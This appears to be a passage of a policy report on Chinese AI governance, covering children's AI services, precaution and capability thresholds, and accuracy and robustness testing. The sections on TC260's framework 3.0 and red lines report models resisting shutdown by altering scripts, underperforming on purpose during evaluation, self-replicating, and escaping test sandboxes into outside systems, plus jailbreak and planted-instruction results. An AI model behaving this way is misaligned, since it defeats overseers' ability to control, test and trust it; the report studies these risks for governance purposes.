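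It's hard to tell how much of the withdrawal was prudence in the sense of the children's principles. According to Zhang, the platforms had too many user-made agents to check one by one, so they closed access to be safe. Stopping a service you can't check is careful, but the companies had run these features for millions of people before a legal deadline arrived, and they may have been concerned mainly about their own liability.

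### Four choices that leave evidence

A duty of prudence needs to be turned into decisions that a regulator, a school or a parent could check, because nobody can inspect a company's state of mind. Four such decisions would cover most of the children's principles, though the Measures require only part of this.

| Choice | What an outsider could ask to see | Nearest duty in the Measures |
|---|---|---|
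| Maturity threshold: the product must first run for a set time without serious faults | The threshold, the date the company set it, and the fault log | None; the safety assessment has no minimum period of use |
| Limited trial: few users, a fixed period and a question to answer | The number of users, the end date and the results | Voluntary testing in a regulator-backed sandbox |
| Stricter settings for vulnerable users | What a new child's account can do by default | Minor mode |
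| Recorded reason for each release | Who approved it, on what evidence, and what would reverse the decision | Assessment report, which need not justify the release |

The dates matter. A company that chooses its threshold after seeing the results has not really set one.

### A homework tutor for eight-year-olds

Suppose a company tests a homework tutor on adults, finds that it answers 97 out of 100 questions correctly, and then offers it unchanged to eight-year-olds. At that rate, a child who asks twenty questions an evening will get about three wrong answers in a school week. Adult testers could recognise these errors, but the child is asking because she doesn't know the answer. The tutor may also be less accurate with children, since adults type clearer questions. And the tests can't show whether a child who uses the tutor every evening learns to do the sums herself.

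The company probably hasn't broken the Measures, because they exclude learning services without sustained emotional interaction. Other guidance is more relevant. According to People's Daily, a 2025 guide for schools bars primary pupils from using open-ended content generation on their own. In September 2026, the Cyberspace Administration published a draft that would require a minor mode for AI services that may affect the cognition of under-16s, as VietTimes reported in *Trung Quốc đề xuất cấm AI làm “bạn đồng hành ảo”*. An AI tutor would seem to be covered, since it is meant to change how a child thinks.

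A prudent company would keep selling the tutor to adults and run a trial for children. The children's version would give hints before answers and refuse open-ended chat. The company might give it to two primary school classes for a term, with a teacher present, and then compare their unaided work with that of similar pupils. Before the trial, the company would write down which result would stop the release. If the pupils who used the tutor did worse on their own at the end of term, the company would not launch the children's version, even if they liked it.

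The tutor could also change category after launch. Suppose the company gives it a name, a warm voice and the ability to remember when the child was sad. Just Security notes that a study bot can become a friend and that the Measures provide no clear way to classify such products. At some point the company would need a guardian's consent, and if the tutor played the child's big sister, the company would be offering a virtual relative, which Article 14 forbids. The company should therefore review the tutor whenever it adds memory or a personality, not only when it improves its maths teaching.

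### Who pays for the delay

Caution can keep useful AI services from the people who need them most. Liu Xiaochun, a scholar of internet law, told People's Daily that AI can make up for gaps in educational resources and offer emotional support, and that protection should not aim to keep children away from it. If a company waits a year to release an AI tutor, a child whose parents can pay for a human tutor loses little, but a child in a village school may lose a year of help, and nobody will record this loss as a harm.

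Leiden Law Blog's *Growing up with AI* argues for more caution over children and AI, but it also gives a good example of children missing out on useful technology. Children's access to exoskeletons, wearable frames that can help them learn to walk, lags far behind adults', at an age when they stand to gain a lot from them. The 2026 rules have had a similar drawback. A 16-year-old boy told the Global Times that he had used Doubao's companion service when he had problems and didn't know whom to talk to. He stopped when the feature closed (Global Times' *New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions*).

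The children with the most to gain from AI are often the least protected from its mistakes. In Sun's survey, 67.9% of families had no rules for using AI, and a wrong answer does more damage in a home where no adult checks the homework. Qin Ling, a school researcher, visited more than twenty rural teaching sites to see how AI companion devices worked for children whose parents had left to find work. The head of one site, in Qinghai, asked her whether the AI could be made to stop saying only nice things. That is one teacher's view, but he was asking for a better product, and prudence is supposed to lead to better products.

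Another answer is that the benefits are also uncertain. According to the Leiden paper, personalised learning might help children, but this isn't self-evident. If nobody has tested the tutor on eight-year-olds, the company can't know that the village child loses anything by waiting. But nobody can discover the benefit until some children use the tutor, so this is a much better argument for a limited trial than for a ban. The trial could start in the schools with the fewest teachers.

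The objection is strongest against crude restrictions. A Beijing pupil told People's Daily that in minor mode she could only ask about homework, and the newspaper found that many children switch the mode off, which removes the protections along with the restrictions. Chu Zhaohui, an education researcher, wants companies to add suitable material to the mode, not only remove features. Delay can also be crude. If a trial has no end date and no question to answer, the village child has to wait for the tutor even though the company is learning nothing from the delay.

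## Precaution: acting before harm is proven

The precautionary principle is a rule to act before a serious harm is proven. It comes from environmental law, where regulators often faced chemicals they didn't understand and damage they couldn't undo. Its weak and strong forms require very different things.

Governments adopted the best-known weak form of the precautionary principle at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. A government can comply while doing rather little, because the Rio text rules out one argument for delay and leaves the choice of measure open.

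The strong form of precaution shifts the burden of proof. Scientists, lawyers and campaigners who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 declared that the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear it. On a strict reading, a company may not start an activity until it has shown that the activity is safe.

Prevention differs from both forms because it deals with a risk that people already understand. A provider practises prevention when it learns that its chatbot leaks phone numbers and repairs the fault. Keeping a new model off the open internet because it might copy itself elsewhere is precaution if nobody has seen it attempt this. Unlike precaution, prudence applies even when there is no threat of disaster.

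A risk can move from precaution to prevention as evidence comes in. In China's official guidance, the risk of losing human control over AI has been making this shift since 2024.

### Two Chinese terms

The everyday Chinese word for prevention is 预防. The 2014 revision of the Environmental Protection Law made "prevention first" (预防为主) one of its principles, aimed mostly at pollution with known causes. The usual term for the precautionary principle, 风险预防, adds the word for risk. The Biosecurity Law of 2020 lists 风险预防 among its principles. The term literally means "risk prevention", so an English reader can easily miss that it refers to precaution.

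Scholars of AI don't always distinguish prevention from precaution. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, proposes a "preventive baseline" (预防性基准) for AI. It consists of safety thresholds, planning for the worst case, and redundancy, so that one failure does not bring down the whole system. Weng's guiding image is an AI "Chernobyl accident". Planning for an accident that has never happened is precaution in the English sense, although he uses the ordinary word for prevention. Redundancy would also be useful against known faults.

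TC260 mostly uses another word, 防范 ("guard against"), which can apply to a proven risk or a merely possible one. A reader has to look at how TC260 describes the risk to tell which kind of duty it means.

### A research clause and a permit system

BAAI's Beijing AI Principles of 2019 contain an early and very mild version of precaution. Under "Long-term Planning", they encourage people to continuously research the potential risks of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth) and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and to consider "strategic designs" that would keep AI beneficial. They do not ask anyone to hold back a system while these risks remain unproven. Another clause calls for governance to match AI's current state of development, so that it does not hinder proper use.

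Zeng Yi, the lead drafter, has since gone further in his own name. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. On a panel in April 2026, he said there was neither scientific evidence nor a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. The panel remarks appear in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a selection of quotations by an American institute that wants governments to coordinate on AI risk. Zeng's argument is close to the strong form of precaution because it treats the lack of proof of safety as the problem.

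The fullest Chinese proposal for strong precaution is the *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), an unofficial model for a future law written by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research academy. It proposes a "negative list" of AI products and services, which a national AI authority would draw up and update. Developers and providers would need a permit before working on anything on the list, and would only have to file with the authorities for everything else.

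An applicant would have to submit a security assessment and show that it had emergency plans, specialists in human supervision, and technical measures to keep the AI safe and controllable. The authority would check the papers within 10 working days and decide within 45 days of accepting them, with a possible extension of 10 days, and would have to explain a refusal. A permit holder would apply again if new technology, new users or a new setting changed the risk, and could lose the permit after repeated security incidents.

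This is the strong form of precaution because the company has to justify its work before it begins. For products not on the list, the scholars chose a lighter rule. Developers and providers would test for security before release, but no official would have to approve the result.

The permit system has two weak points. The scholars wanted a security assessment before research starts, when an applicant may have no model yet and could probably offer little more than a plan. The criteria for the list are also narrow. The authority would weigh AI's economic and social importance and the harm that could follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed or illegally obtained it. These are all things that people do to a system, so a model that ignores its instructions without outside interference does not clearly fit, although Article 4 of the draft says that humans must always be able to supervise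 and control AI.

China has not adopted the permit system. In August 2026 a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

### How loss of control moved up TC260's list

TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. None of the three is binding, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says regulators may use version 3.0 as a benchmark (China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026)). The treatment of loss of control changed a good deal between versions.

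| Version | Place in the framework | What TC260 describes | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Last of the ethical risks | A future AI that gathers resources, copies itself and tries to seize control | Registration above an unstated capability threshold |
| 2.0 (2025) | Also a governance principle | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Circuit breakers and one-click control |
| 3.0 (2026) | Also a present risk inside models | Models that resist shutdown, hide abilities or break out of tests | Risk grading and a separate appendix on agents |

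TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) describes a future danger, one sign of which is AI becoming "self-aware". The Straits Times translates the Chinese text as saying that such a future "could not be ruled out". This is weak precaution, in which possibility alone is enough to list a risk. The proposed response was limited. The countermeasures for ethical risks include emergency controls in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure, but none is aimed at self-replication. Registration comes closer, since it would apply to systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" passed a certain threshold, but TC260 gave no figure, so developers could not tell whether their models exceeded it.

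TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 (Lin, 2025, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*). Its response was more definite than before. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points to a new appendix, in which human control comes first and people should keep the final decision at critical stages. The circuit breakers and one-click controls were for "extreme situations". Version 2.0 also included a warning that extremists might obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through AI. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, saw the attention to such extreme risks as one of the most important updates and wrote that it brought existential risks into policy.

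The possibility of a leap in intelligence weakens the case for waiting. Regulators can watch for trouble and respond if AI improves gradually, but they need controls in place before any sudden improvement.

Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration (新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)). Here TC260 lists unexpected behaviour among the safety risks of models themselves, next to false answers and injected commands. A box cites industry reports of three kinds of case:

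- Some models refused to stop when users told them to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script.
- Some noticed that they were under evaluation and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of their test environment to improve their scores and intruded into real outside systems.

TC260 gives no model names or dates in the box, and its evidence is second-hand. The third kind of case closely resembles the July 2026 intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In August, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around a testing sandbox (a sealed environment for trials) at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times.

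For behaviour of this kind, the developer's duty is now closer to prevention than to precaution. A company that gives an agent access to its servers can no longer say that nobody has seen a model resist shutdown. Developers know what to test for, although the causes are still partly unclear and the few reported cases don't show how often it will happen.

The larger fear, that AI will outpace human control, still calls for precaution. TC260's preface bases its warning about this on signs that AI increasingly improves itself, but in response TC260 asks only for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕) and active research towards common rules for catastrophic risks. That is not much stronger than what BAAI asked for in 2019. TC260's fifth principle goes further, calling for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. The list follows,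 almost item by item, a speech that Xi Jinping gave in Shanghai in July 2026, as MIRI quotes it, so the principle has high-level political backing even though the framework has no legal force.

Wen says that the level of safety measures should depend on the specific risks identified during innovation. This works well for prevention but badly for precaution, because a risk that nobody has identified yet would call for no measures. TC260's grading scheme partly avoids this problem. It grades risk by the use, the scale of use and the system's level of intelligence, so a highly capable system can receive a high grade before anyone knows exactly how it might do harm. According to a commentary on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, version 3.0 has five grades, with detailed rules to follow for each industry.

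### How a threshold makes precaution testable

A duty to "guard against loss of control" is as hard to check as a promise to improve controllability. A threshold makes the duty easier to check by tying it to what a model can do. The most developed Chinese example is the voluntary Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. The laboratory is a state-backed research institute that also builds models, and Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

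*超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang Qingfeng and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University report on superintelligence, summarises an approach in which a developer identifies risks, sets thresholds, analyses the model, judges the result, reduces the risk and governs the whole process. The risks fall into four groups: misuse, loss of control, accidents and harm to society as a system. The thresholds are yellow lines, which give early warning, and red lines, which mark an intolerable risk.

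Self-replication shows how the parts fit together. The figures here are invented for illustration.

1. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as a model copying itself to another computer and keeping the copy running without help.
2. It sets a yellow line below the point of danger. For instance, the model succeeds in two out of ten attempts on a sealed network when testers ask it to.
3. It sets a red line where the harm would become intolerable. The model might succeed in most attempts on a network with ordinary defences.
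4. It commits itself in advance to a response at each line, and repeats the tests as the model changes.

In the framework, a model below the yellow line is in the green zone and can go into routine use with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. In the red zone, the developer suspends development, deployment or both. The analysis also covers where the model runs and who might misuse it, because a capability that is harmless on an isolated computer may be dangerous on a power company's network.

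The yellow line works like weak precaution, since the developer acts even though nobody has shown that the model will do harm. The red line is closer to strong precaution, because work stops until the developer can reduce the risk. An outsider can check both by asking for the test result and what the developer did next.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), the partners applied the framework by testing recent models in seven areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Most stayed in the green zone for self-replication and strategic deception, though certain reasoning models were in the yellow zone.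 The testers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and said that firmer claims would need closer study.

These results are old. The models came out before agents broke into outside systems in 2026, and the green result for cyberattack in particular is weak evidence about current models.

Where a red line is set matters as much as the test, because a developer who is free to choose the threshold can also determine the result. In December 2024, Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University tested two open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) for self-replication. They gave each model a set of tools, told it to copy itself and checked whether a separate copy was running. Meta's Llama model succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen model in 90%. The Fudan team concluded that AI had already passed the red line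 for self-replication. Seven months later, the Shanghai partners found no model that had passed their own red line. The two groups may both have measured correctly, because copying oneself on request in a laboratory is a much lower threshold than spreading against resistance.

Yang and colleagues raise a deeper objection. They accept that the method works for ordinary AI, but argue that it fails for superintelligence because it assumes that AI advances smoothly through levels and remains a tool, and that people can estimate the chance of harm. The last point is partly mistaken, because a developer can set a threshold by judging which abilities would make a catastrophe possible, without estimating its probability. The point about smooth progress is much stronger, because a yellow line gives a warning only if a model spends some time between yellow and red. After the kind of leap that TC260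 described in version 2.0, a model could pass both lines between tests.

Even without a leap, a model that underperforms on purpose can make a test show green when the true result is yellow. A developer can respond by testing more often, setting the yellow line lower, or treating signs of concealment as a crossing. All three depend on good testing, and China has gaps there. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, said that routine professional testing of safety guardrails still needed to be put in place (央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)). In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described the intended remedy, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. At least the company that draws the line would then not be the only one deciding whether its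 model has crossed it.

### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the principle forbids regulating, not regulating and every course in between, because each carries some risk. A new drug may have unknown side effects, so the principle requires regulators to keep it off the market. But patients may die without it, so the principle also forbids keeping it off the market. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others, usually preferring familiar dangers to new ones. He considers the weak form sensible.

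Hugging Face faced this problem after the July intrusion. According to The Straits Times, it investigated the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, because more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. Restrictions on what a model will do in cybersecurity are a precaution against misuse, but here they hindered a victim's investigation. Lifting them is also a risk, because anyone, including an attacker, can modify an open-weight model.

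Defenders of precaution have narrowed the principle in reply. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) would apply it only where people can't assign reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and they have little to gain from taking the risk. The first two conditions seem to hold for a loss of control over very advanced AI. The third is in dispute because many people expect AI to bring new medicines and much greater wealth.

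Daniel Steel, another philosopher, offers a reply that is easier to use in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). He argues that people should apply the same standard of evidence to the harms of a remedy as to the danger it addresses. If a plausible mechanism is enough reason to take loss of control seriously, it is also enough for the harm of delay. A worldwide ban on advanced AI might fail this test, since many people could plausibly die because of missed treatments. Testing a model on a sealed network for a month before release would probably pass, because it is hard to describe a catastrophe that the delay would cause.

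Sunstein accepts a limited version of the precautionary principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as regulators count the costs and dangers of the precautions. His objection is therefore strong against a rule that every AI product must be proven safe before release, but much weaker against the negative list or the red lines, which confine strict treatment to a few products or capabilities. Whoever decides what goes on the list should still weigh the drawbacks of delay.

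### The argument that falling behind is dangerous

China's position is a national version of Sunstein's point: a country that develops AI too slowly also puts its security at risk. The day after version 3.0 appeared, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated the official formula of equal emphasis on development and security (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026)). TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) in the same passage where it makes guarding against risk the starting point and the goal.

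Most of the steps in this argument come from TC260. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper, faster and more adaptable, so defences that rely on fixed rules may fail. Uneven progress in AI between countries also upsets the balance of cyber power. A country with weaker AI is therefore more exposed, whatever its own safety rules. TC260 also lists supply cuts among the inherent risks of AI, because a few countries use export controls to block access to chips and software. The day before the framework's release, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

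The argument is good for cyber defence, where a defender with an old model is at a disadvantage against an attacker with a new one, but it is much less convincing for loss of control. A model that escapes its developer's control endangers the developer's own country first, and building it sooner does not protect that country. The development that helps with this risk is research into control and testing, which a country can speed up without releasing more powerful models.

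Every government can also use competition with other countries as a reason to hurry. If the United States hurries because of China and China hurries because of the United States, both may end up with less time for testing than either wanted. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition" between countries at Davos in January 2025, and BAAI had wanted to avoid a "malicious AI race" in 2019. Sheehan and Singer nevertheless judged in 2025 that China gave development opportunities more weight than risk in both its rhetoric and its practice.

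TC260 combines the two aims through the regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out new technology under supervision and have room to make and correct mistakes. According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 adds entry criteria for each field and conditions under which a company is exempt from liability. A sandbox suits mistakes that a company can reverse, such as a delivery robot taking a wrong turn or a customer service agent issuing the wrong refund. If a model copies itself to computers outside the company's control, the company may be unable to undo the mistake, so it would need to test the model for this ability before the trial begins.

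## Accuracy and robustness, and how they are measured

Accuracy is how often a system's output is correct on a stated task and a stated test set, whose right answers the testers already know. Robustness is how well that performance holds when inputs are noisy, unusual or deliberately altered. Both are easier to check than prudence or precaution because they can be measured in numbers, but the numbers are easy to misread.

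### Four ways of counting correct answers

The formula for accuracy is:

Accuracy = (1/n) × Σ c(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here n is the number of cases in the test set, xᵢ is one input (a lung scan, say) and yᵢ is its correct answer. The term c(xᵢ, yᵢ) equals 1 if the system gives the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't, and Σ adds these values over all n cases. A system that reads 95 out of 100 scans correctly has an accuracy of 95%.

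This formula counts all mistakes equally, but a doctor cares whether the system missed a tumour or raised a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears.

Calibration applies to systems that attach probabilities to their predictions. A system is well calibrated if those probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, of the patients given an 80% chance of illness, about 80% should turn out to be ill. Testers can check this by grouping cases with similar probabilities and counting the outcomes. If 200 patients were given an 80% chance and only 100 were ill, the system is overconfident.

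A well-calibrated system can still be useless. If 1% of a population is ill, a program that gives everyone a 1% chance of illness is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the ill from the healthy. Poor calibration, however, makes stated confidence misleading, which is a problem in industry as well as medicine. According to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, energy companies want the AI that schedules work in coal mines to attach a confidence figure to each output, and a set of built-in safety rules then checks the output. This check is wise because a miscalibrated system can assign high confidence to a dangerous instruction.

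### A screening service for 10,000 people

Suppose an AI service screens 10,000 people for a disease that 1% of them have. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 95%.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| All clear | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The service is right about 9,500 of the 10,000 people, so its accuracy is 95%. But only 95 of its 590 alarms are true, or 16%. A supervising doctor who hears "95% accurate" might think a patient who triggers an alarm is almost certainly ill, when the patient is probably healthy. The doctor can trust an all-clear much more, since only 5 of 9,410 are wrong, though those five people may go home and ignore their symptoms.

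A program that told all 10,000 people they were healthy would be 99% accurate. That is more accurate than the screening service, even though the program would miss everyone who was ill.

How often an alarm is right also depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. In a hospital clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the same service would raise 1,900 true alarms and 400 false ones for every 10,000 patients. An alarm would be right 83% of the time, although sensitivity, specificity and accuracy would all still be 95%.

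The provider can change the balance between missed cases and false alarms by moving the cut-off for an alarm. If a lower cut-off raises sensitivity to 99% and reduces specificity to 90%, the service misses one ill person instead of five among the original 10,000 people. It also produces 990 false alarms, and its accuracy falls to about 90%. The change may be worthwhile if an alarm leads to a cheap blood test, but not if it leads to surgery. A provider that only tries to maximise accuracy would reject the change in both cases because it lowers accuracy.

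A test also needs enough ill people to measure sensitivity precisely. If the provider tested the service on 2,000 people from the general population, only about 20 would have been ill. If the service detected 19 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 95%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 99%. Testers can include a larger share of ill people to get a more precise estimate, but the test group then no longer resembles the population, so the overall accuracy measured in the test won't apply to ordinary use.

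A doctor therefore needs to know the sensitivity, the specificity, how many people in the test were ill and roughly how common the disease is among her own patients, none of which she can get from a single accuracy figure.

Banks face the same problem when they screen for fake faces. According to CAICT, Ant Group's technology arm announced a detector for AI face-swapping in December 2024, with accuracy above 98% on several test sets. Suppose the detector correctly identifies 98% of fakes and 98% of real faces, and one in every 1,000 identity checks involves a fake. In 100,000 checks, it would catch 98 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 1,998 real customers, about twenty for each fake it caught. The detector could still be useful, because a bank can ask a flagged customer for another form of identification, but a flag would be a poor reason to freeze an account automatically.

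### Robustness as a worst case

Robustness needs a list of the changes that the system should withstand. For a lung scan, the list might include a slightly darker image and a rotation of two degrees. The formula for worst-case accuracy is:

Worst-case accuracy = (1/n) × Σ min c(x′, yᵢ), over all x′ in S(xᵢ)

S(xᵢ) is the set of allowed versions of the input xᵢ, including the original, and x′ is any one of them. The other symbols mean the same as before. Because the formula takes the minimum, a case counts as correct only if the system gets every allowed version right.

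Suppose a system reads 95 of 100 scans correctly. It gets seven of those 95 wrong when the images are darker, and a different eight wrong when they are rotated. Its accuracy is 88% on the darker images and 87% on the rotated ones, but its worst-case accuracy is 80%, because it reads only 80 scans correctly under every condition. Averaging the accuracy across conditions would hide this. The worst case matters most when somebody is trying to cause an error, since an attacker will choose whichever change works.

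The input changes allowed in a robustness test must leave the right answer the same. A medical chatbot should give the same advice if a patient misspells the name of a drug, but not if she changes "milligrams" to "grams". The changes should also suit the setting where the system will be used. A rural clinic is more likely to have problems with scans from a different make of machine than with an attacker who edits pixels.

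Testers usually can't try every allowed change. Even tiny alterations to an image's many pixels can be combined in more ways than any computer could check, so testers search for harmful changes and report what they find. Because a search can miss harmful changes, the measured score is usually an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, and a better attack could lower that score.

### What Chinese standards ask of a test

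The national standard on this subject is GB/T 42888-2023, *Information security technology—Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms* (2023), issued by China's market regulator (SAMR) and its standards administration (SAC). It took effect on 1 March 2024, and a commercial standards database still listed it as valid in December 2025. It covers recommendation, scheduling and content-generation algorithms, and sets out an assessment process, from preparation and a test plan to a final report. It is a recommended standard meant to guide providers, though regulators may also refer to it.

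Two group standards give more detail on testing. An electronics industry federation issued T/CFEII 0019-2024, *人工智能融合应用安全可信管理指南* (2024), which Baidu, Ant Group and SenseTime helped draft. Sichuan province's cyberspace security association issued T/CSAS 0030-2025, *人工智能算法安全评估规范* (2025). The Sichuan standard came into force on 29 December 2025 and cites GB/T 42888-2023 as one of the standards needed to apply it.

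| | T/CFEII 0019-2024 | T/CSAS 0030-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Represent the intended users and uses; share the features of the training data | Do not overlap with the training data |
| Changes to inputs | Adversarial examples, noise and fault-tolerance tests | Attacks with and without inside knowledge of the model; jailbreaks and injected commands for generative AI |
| Timing | Before launch, with monitoring for falling accuracy afterwards; reliability again after retraining or a major change | During testing, and again before an updated generative model goes out |
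| Records | Test reports, logs, and the data, settings and results for each model version | Inputs, outputs, settings and results, plus a report with evidence and proposed repairs |
| Pass mark | None | Example thresholds for four security levels |

An adversarial example is an input with a small change designed to make the system fail. In Sichuan's "white-box" test, testers have access to the model's inner workings. They load the model and the test data and calculate how slightly changing each part of an input would affect the model's error. They use the result to build altered inputs, run the model on them and count the failures. In a "black-box" test, testers see only the inputs and outputs, so they use trial and error to find changes that cause failures.

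The main result is the attack success rate, the number of successful attack samples divided by the total number of attack samples. If testers attack only cases that the system first got right, they can use this rate and the system's ordinary accuracy to calculate its worst-case accuracy. A system with 95% ordinary accuracy and a 10% attack success rate keeps 90% of its correct answers, so its accuracy under that attack is 85.5%. This calculation does not work if testers also include cases that the system already got wrong, so a report should say how they chose the cases.

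The two standards could conflict over test data. The federation wants test data to share the features of the training data, whereas Sichuan warns that very similar data can hide the fact that a system cannot deal with new cases. Both positions make sense if the training data represent the people who will use the service. But if a company trained its lung-scan reader on scans from large city hospitals, a test set with the same features would show very little about how well it works for rural patients. In that case, the federation's other requirement, that test data cover all the intended uses, should take priority.

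The federation lets companies run their own tests but wants the staff who review a project's safety risks to be independent of those who build and deploy the model. It also asks companies to tell users the results of accuracy and robustness evaluations. These results could give the supervising doctor the figures she needs, but a company could comply by reporting a single percentage.

The federation defines robustness as maintaining performance "in any circumstances" (在任何情况下), a definition borrowed from a national standard on AI terms. No system could literally meet this definition, and no test could prove that one had. Elsewhere the federation is more practical, asking developers to work out how robust a system needs to be from where and how people will use it. This amounts to choosing the set S in the formula, which is probably the most important decision in the test.

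The Sichuan association comes closest to setting a pass mark. For systems that classify inputs, its example thresholds allow an attack success rate of up to 30% at the "standard" level, 10% at the "enhanced" level and 5% at the "strict" level. Evaluators are to set the actual figures according to the use. Some of the examples look lenient. At the strict level, an attacker must need at least 30 queries on average for each success, which a simple script could send in about a minute.

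A larger problem with the scoring is that averaging can hide a weak result. In a worked example for a text model, the association gives equal weight to the share of prohibited requests the model refuses and to how closely a copycat model can reproduce its answers. The example model refuses 96% and scores 95 on copying, so its average is 95.5. Any average of 75 or more earns the strict level, which is the top grade. A model that refused only 60% of prohibited requests and answered the other 40% would reach only the standard level on refusals. With the same copying score, however, it would average 77.5 and earn the strict level overall. Grading a model by its weakest result would avoid this.

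Refusal rates have another weakness. A model that refuses every question would score 100%, so testers also need to ask ordinary questions that it should answer. TC260 sets pass marks for generated content in its launch tests, but these cover whether the content is acceptable, not whether a medical answer is correct.

A newer national standard, GB/T 45288.2-2025, *人工智能 大模型 第2部分:评测指标与方法* (2025), covers the evaluation of large AI models in general. Its introduction says that more than a hundred models and leaderboards have left users unable to judge how good a product is. The standard is for buyers as well as providers, but it is a recommended standard, so its effect depends on who uses it. Jia Kai, a governance scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, similarly expected the results of TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI to depend on regulators, developers and outside evaluators.

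### What evaluators have found

In CAICT's tests, language models hallucinated in more than 10% of their outputs, and models that also handle images or other media did so in more than 30%. A hallucination is a false or unfounded statement that the model presents as fact. CAICT's testing method distinguishes two kinds. A factual hallucination conflicts with what is true, and testers detect it by comparing the output with reliable sources or a bank of standard answers. A faithfulness hallucination conflicts with the user's own material or the earlier conversation. For example, if a doctor asks a chatbot to summarize a patient's notes and it adds an allergy that appears nowhere in them, that is a faithfulness hallucination, even if every general statement about the allergy is true.

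These figures are too high for a service that gives medical advice without checks, but they are of little use for judging any particular product. CAICT published them without naming the models, describing the questions or separating Chinese models from foreign ones. The averages also would not show whether a model does much better on common illnesses than on rare ones.

CAICT runs its main safety benchmark through AIIA with more than 30 other organisations. CAICT says the benchmark contains over a million test items and more than 20 methods of attack, such as hiding a harmful request in an innocent-looking prompt. A separate set for models that write code has more than 15,000 items, built partly from real open-source projects and covering nine programming languages. The scale makes it harder for a company to pass by fixing a few well-known weaknesses, but the benchmark can still omit a situation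 that matters to a particular hospital. CAICT's report gives no scores for named models.

CAICT has ties to the industry ministry and to AIIA's member companies, so it is not a disinterested evaluator. It also thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu for supporting the report. It still published unflattering averages, but it did not name the worst model, which would have been stronger evidence of its independence.

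In September 2025, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of seven named models, three from DeepSeek and four American, on 19 benchmarks. The best American model outperformed DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity.

The models differed much more in their resistance to misuse. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely, on average, to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

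CAISI has interests of its own. It is part of the Commerce Department, and the Trump administration directed it to evaluate Chinese models as part of an AI plan that aims at American dominance in the field. CAISI also chose both the benchmarks and the comparison. That is a good reason for another laboratory to repeat the tests, but a gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss as a matter of presentation. The results describe models from 2025, which DeepSeek has since replaced. They also don't show how safe a service is, because a provider that builds on an open-weight model can add its own filters or remove safeguards.

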